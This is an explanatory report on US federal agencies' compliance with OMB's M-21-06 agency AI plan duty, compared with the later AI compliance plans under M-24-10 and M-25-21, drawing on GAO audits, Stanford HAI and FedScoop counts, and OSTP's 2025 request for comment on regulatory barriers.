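The change of administration in January 2021 is a plausible cause, but there is no direct evidence for it. None of the four departments mentioned it to GAO. President Biden left both Executive Order 13859 and M-21-06 in force, and the responses from USAID and Energy are dated after he took office. Officials may still have guessed that a Trump memorandum about removing barriers to AI would matter less to the new White House.

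On his first day in office, Biden signed Executive Order 13992, which revoked several of Trump's orders on regulation. One of them, Executive Order 13891 of October 2019, was the basis for the web pages where agencies were supposed to post their plans. It required agencies to put their guidance documents in a single searchable place online, and OMB had chosen the "/guidance" address to carry it out. Biden also told OMB and the agencies to move promptly to rescind the policies that implemented the revoked orders, and some agencies closed their guidance portals.

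The revocation did not cancel the duty to post a plan, because M-21-06 separately instructed agencies to use the address. But an agency that was closing its portal in early 2021 had to post the plan elsewhere or keep the address working for this one document. Some plans may have gone to OIRA and never been posted online, which would make the Stanford figure too high. The revocation is a much weaker explanation for why Agriculture, Homeland Security, the Interior and Transportation still had no AI plan in September 2023.

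## How later OMB memoranda changed the reporting duty

Since M-21-06, OMB has twice told agencies to publish AI plans, and more agencies complied. M-24-10, titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), and its replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), concern AI that agencies use themselves, whereas M-21-06 concerns AI that companies and other outsiders develop and use. For example, HHS would describe its use of a language model to sort mail in a compliance plan under the later memoranda, but its regulation of a company's software for reading scans in an agency AI plan under M-21-06.

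Both later memoranda exclude "regulatory actions designed to prescribe law or policy regarding non-agency uses of AI", which are the whole subject of M-21-06. A compliance plan therefore can't replace a missing agency AI plan. The two kinds of plan are easy to confuse because the 2019 executive order and the law behind the compliance plans both require a plan "to achieve consistency with" an OMB memorandum.

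The comparison is still useful because OMB gave agencies almost the same task each time: write a document within 180 days, send it to OMB and post it online.

### The duties compared

| Feature | Agency AI plan (M-21-06) | Compliance plan (M-24-10, M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive Order 13859 | AI in Government Act of 2020 |
| Agencies covered | Implementing agencies with regulatory authorities | Nearly all executive agencies, including independent regulators |
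| Responsible official | None below the agency head | Chief AI Officer |
| Deadline | 17 May 2021 | 24 September 2024; 30 September 2025 |
| Repeats | No | Every two years until 2036 |
| Public posting | Yes | Yes |
| OMB template | Yes | Yes |
| If there is nothing to report | No separate option | Written statement that the agency does not use AI and does not expect to |

The compliance plans have a firmer legal basis than the agency AI plans because Congress required only the compliance plans, in the *AI in Government Act of 2020* (United States Congress, 2020). In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was President Biden's main order on AI and part of the legal basis for M-24-10. OMB rewrote the memorandum, but agencies still had to file compliance plans because a President cannot revoke an act of Congress.

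The Act required each agency to publicly post either a plan or a no-use statement, and it required OMB to supply a template. It became law on 27 December 2020, 40 days after OMB issued M-21-06 and almost five months before any agency AI plan was due. The public posting and the no-use statement were therefore not improvements that OMB made after M-21-06 went badly.

The later memoranda make it much clearer which agencies are covered. They apply to every agency that meets the definition in 44 U.S.C. 3502(1), so an agency's lawyers can look up whether it has to file instead of finding out whether the co-chairs of a White House committee once designated it.

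M-24-10 required each agency head to appoint a Chief AI Officer within 60 days and listed developing the compliance plan among the officer's duties. M-25-21 keeps the position but assigns the plan to the agency head and omits it from the officer's listed duties. It also lowers the officer's minimum rank at smaller agencies by one grade. Stanford HAI found that 71 of the 80 officers whose names agencies had published by October 2024 also held another post, often chief information officer.

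The no-use statement distinguishes an agency with nothing to report from one that ignored the request, which M-21-06 gave no way to do. The equivalent for agency AI plans would be a statement that the agency has no power to regulate AI. GAO collected 16 such answers for its 2023 audit, and most of those agencies had posted nothing. This statement would be harder to trust than a no-use statement, because an agency can check whether it uses AI by asking its own offices, but whether it has power over AI depends on how its lawyers read its statutes.

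GAO lists compliance plans as an annual duty, but M-25-21 requires them every two years and also within 180 days of any update to the memorandum. OMB must issue an update by 3 April 2027, so under the memorandum's terms the next plans should be due by 30 September 2027.

### How many agencies filed compliance plans

The best count is for 2024. By 20 October, less than four weeks after the deadline, Stanford HAI had found documents from 55 agencies: 42 compliance plans and 13 no-use statements. All 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act (the CFO Act), which include every cabinet department, had posted a plan, five of them late. Six of 11 other large agencies had posted a plan or a statement, three of them late.

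This is the source of the 86% figure (30 of 35 large agencies). Only 22 of the 35, or 63%, met the deadline. When smaller agencies are included and each bureau is counted with its parent department, 55 of 86 agencies (64%) filed at all.

The fairest comparison with M-21-06 looks at the same agencies under both requirements. Of the 15 executive departments, 3 had posted an agency AI plan eighteen months after its deadline, while all 15 had posted a compliance plan within four weeks of its deadline. The two tasks were not equally easy, but that seems unlikely to fully explain such a large gap.

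An agency could file a plan without giving much detail, however. Stanford HAI scored the 42 plans against 18 criteria from OMB's template, which it had to reconstruct from sentences that appeared word for word in several plans. It found that 37 plans mentioned an internal body to oversee AI, but only 9 explained how the agency would implement its safeguards for generative AI.

The compliance plans also discuss "barriers", which readers could mistake for answers to M-21-06. In these plans a barrier is whatever slows down the agency's own use of AI, while in an agency AI plan it is something like a rule that stops a company from selling a product. The 28 agencies that reported barriers in 2024 mostly meant a shortage of money, skilled staff, computing services or good data. The Treasury complained that federal definitions of AI kept changing.

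There is no equally good count for 2025. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* found roughly 20 compliance plans after the 30 September deadline. For nine of the roughly two dozen CFO Act agencies, it could find neither a plan nor the separate AI strategy that M-25-21 requires, and two more had posted only a strategy. That leaves about half of these agencies with a compliance plan, compared with all 24 the year before.

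The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because FedScoop's count is a minimum. The government shut down on 1 October 2025, the day after the deadline, and two agencies mentioned the shutdown to FedScoop. The Departments of Justice and Defense said they would post documents later. FedScoop listed the Department of Agriculture (USDA) as having only a strategy, but USDA's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) is now online, and the department says it sent the plan to OMB in September.

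FedScoop also noticed that Energy, the General Services Administration and VA had described some of their barriers in nearly the same words as in 2024. Their problems may not have changed, but a recurring duty with a fixed template also makes it easy to resubmit last year's text, and counting filings will not reveal this.

### Which lessons the comparison supports

Most lessons from these results are inferences from comparing the two duties, because OMB and GAO stated few themselves. In M-24-10, OMB wrote that it wanted Chief AI Officers in order to improve accountability, and it cited the 2020 Act as the reason for compliance plans. It did not mention the agency AI plans in either explanation. GAO did draw one lesson directly from M-21-06 when it recommended that OSTP tell agencies whether the memorandum covers them.

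The 180-day limit, the template and the requirement to post online can't explain the improvement, because both duties had them. More money is also an unlikely cause. About two thirds of agencies had not specifically asked Congress to fund AI work for 2025, and the Department of Commerce filed a plan even though it described AI governance as "broadly unfunded".

The best-supported explanation for the increase in published plans is that the later memoranda clearly applied to these agencies. None of the 19 independent regulators in Stanford's 2022 search had posted an agency AI plan. In 2025, FedScoop found compliance plans from at least five: the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Reserve. The agencies may also have found it easier to describe their own software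 than their powers to regulate other people's software.

Some direct evidence suggests that having a responsible official helps. Stanford HAI interviewed Chief AI Officers and reported that appointees from inside an agency already knew its systems and data, which had been critical for meeting deadlines. The interviewees had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible. If no one is named to handle a request, it can stall between the legal and technology offices for a long time.

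Several other things changed at once, including the statutory basis, the no-use option and the attention AI received after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. There have been too few rounds of filing to tell how much each contributed. The 2025 results are also a reason not to rely too much on the duty's design, because the duty was almost the same as in 2024 and fewer large agencies seem to have posted on time.

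GAO reported an even better result in September 2024. It examined 13 requirements of Executive Order 14110 and found that the government had fully implemented them all. But GAO chose these from more than 100 requirements in the order, selecting ones with clear deliverables due by the end of March 2024. A few central bodies were responsible for them: the Executive Office of the President, OMB, OSTP, the General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management, with some help from federal technology teams. Some were undemanding, such as a requirement that a board "consider" giving priority to AI projects. GAO also counted one item as fully implemented although the General Services Administration finished it late, on 27 June.

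This is good evidence that the White House and its close partners can carry out specific tasks they are watching, but not much evidence about whether dozens of departments and regulators will each write a plan, which is where M-21-06 failed.

### Later attempts to map powers and barriers

The compliance plans did not finish the original task, so the government still had no full list of the laws that let agencies regulate private-sector AI or of the rules that hindered it.

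In 2024, two advocacy organizations, the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, suggested in *Recommendations for the White House To Take Further Action on AI* that the President order agencies to "comprehensively complete the inventory of statutory authorities first requested" in M-21-06. Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues wrote in the paper that most agencies had failed to comply or had complied incompletely, and told readers to compare HHS's response with Energy's.

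In M-21-06, OMB asked agencies about their powers but mostly urged restraint. Shaw and colleagues wanted agencies to use those powers, so they proposed that each agency also plan how to apply them to private-sector AI. Agencies would first have to identify any policy or program that private use of AI might undermine. This would fill the gap in OMB's form about harms that existing rules miss. Shaw and colleagues also suggested that Chief AI Officers might do the work, which would have made them responsible for the list.

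The White House does not seem to have taken up the idea. GAO's history of major federal actions on AI up to July 2025 includes no such order.

The second Trump administration returned to the other part of the task, identifying barriers to AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told OMB to work with agencies to find and change rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also told OSTP to ask businesses and the public about such rules. MeriTalk's *OSTP Wants Feedback on AI Regulations* describes the resulting request as meeting that directive.

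OSTP's notice appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on 26 September 2025 and gave people until 27 October to reply. It covered statutes, regulations, guidance, forms and administrative processes. ASME's *OSTP Seeks Input on Regulatory Reform to Support AI Innovation*, from a society of mechanical engineers, lists the five kinds of barrier that OSTP asked about:

- requirements that assume human supervision or a process that does not change
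- legal concepts that make it difficult to accommodate AI systems
- uncertainty about whether a rule applies or how an agency will enforce it
- rules that explicitly limit the use of AI
- organizational problems, such as an agency without enough capacity or trained staff

This improves on the single "barriers" box in M-21-06. The brake standard that requires a foot control would go under the first heading, and VA's privacy laws might go under the second. Separate headings show readers what change each complaint calls for, such as an amendment for an outdated assumption or perhaps only a page of guidance for uncertainty. A full set of agency AI plans could have removed some of that uncertainty.

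On 23 December 2025, HHS published a narrower request in the Federal Register (2025) about AI in clinical care. It asked which of its regulations, payment policies and programs it should change, and asked people to cite the exact provisions. HHS had listed ten barriers itself in its 2021 agency AI plan, but now it was asking doctors, patients and companies to identify barriers. Comments closed on 23 February 2026.

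HHS had published a new AI strategy less than three weeks earlier, in response to M-25-21. The department describes the strategy as mainly about its own internal use of AI. HHS thus wrote about its own AI but asked the public about AI outside the department, although in 2021 OMB had expected agencies to write about both.

### What changes when the public answers

A company usually knows better than a regulator which rule delays its product and what the delay costs, so M-21-06 directed agencies to consult stakeholders before listing barriers. Readers of the plans, however, had to trust that the consultation had happened. When an agency asks for comments publicly, they can often read the complaints. HHS promised to post every comment it received by the deadline.

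The public can't authoritatively answer the question about an agency's powers. Companies can use an agency's account of its own statutes to judge how it is likely to act, but a trade association's letter isn't binding on anyone.

The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a research group generally skeptical of regulation, answered that question anyway. It told OSTP that technology-neutral laws already deal with most harms from AI, and named the Federal Trade Commission among the agencies that enforce them. HHS adopted this broad reading of "statutory authority", and EPA rejected it. The group used it to argue against new AI rules, while Shaw and colleagues had used much the same premise to argue for more regulation. A list of existing powers is useful to both sides, so it is odd that so few agencies have produced one.

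The people who reply are also not a representative sample, because groups with staff and a strong interest in the result are the most likely to write. Americans for Prosperity (2025), which campaigns for less regulation, warned OSTP that many rules predate modern AI and can hold it back. That is probably true, but OSTP had asked only for rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, not about harm from AI products. HHS was more even-handed, asking what concerns patients and caregivers had and where AI tools had fallen short.

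A public request has no compliance rate because no one is required to reply. If no one mentions a rule, it may be harmless, or the companies it affects may not have heard about the request. An agency AI plan at least assigns someone to look for harmful rules, and a missing plan shows that this search may not have happened.

According to ASME, OSTP planned to use the replies when coordinating with agencies on new guidance, pilot programs and changes to rules. An agency would still have to find the provision behind each complaint, check whether it has the power to change that provision and decide whether the rule still serves a purpose. This is close to the review that M-21-06 asked for, with the public providing an initial version of one answer.

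The missing list of powers may matter more in future. Compliance Alliance's *White House Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a trade newsletter, reports that the administration's March 2026 framework rejects a new federal rulemaking body for AI and favors existing regulators. Such a policy depends on those regulators' powers.

### Whether M-21-06 is still in force

The best available evidence suggests that M-21-06 was still in force in July 2025. GAO included it among the three OMB memoranda it reviewed for current AI requirements, and noted that Executive Order 13859 "remains in effect". M-25-21 rescinded M-24-10 but not M-21-06. However, GAO relied on the documents, and OMB declined to meet the auditors and did not comment on their draft.

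None of the 94 requirements that GAO listed comes from M-21-06. GAO included only government-wide requirements with work still to come, and the agency AI plans were a single task due in 2021, so their absence doesn't mean the memorandum had lapsed. An agency that filed on time has nothing more to do, but one that never filed is still late, and GAO continues to treat the duty as binding in its recommendations to Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior.

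Those three departments had promised to finish by December 2024, but GAO's later review suggests that they did not. GAO reported that, as of July 2025, only OMB, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Transportation had implemented any of the 35 recommendations it made to 19 agencies in its 2023 audit. The departments that had promised to finish may have sent OMB a plan without giving GAO the evidence, but GAO had been asking for that evidence since 2023.

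Transportation's plan, submitted in April 2024, is the only agency AI plan that can be confidently dated to after 2022, though Justice's undated plan may be as recent. None of the five agencies with a posted response appears to have updated it, and M-21-06 does not require them to. HHS's list of statutes still describes the law as it stood in 2021.
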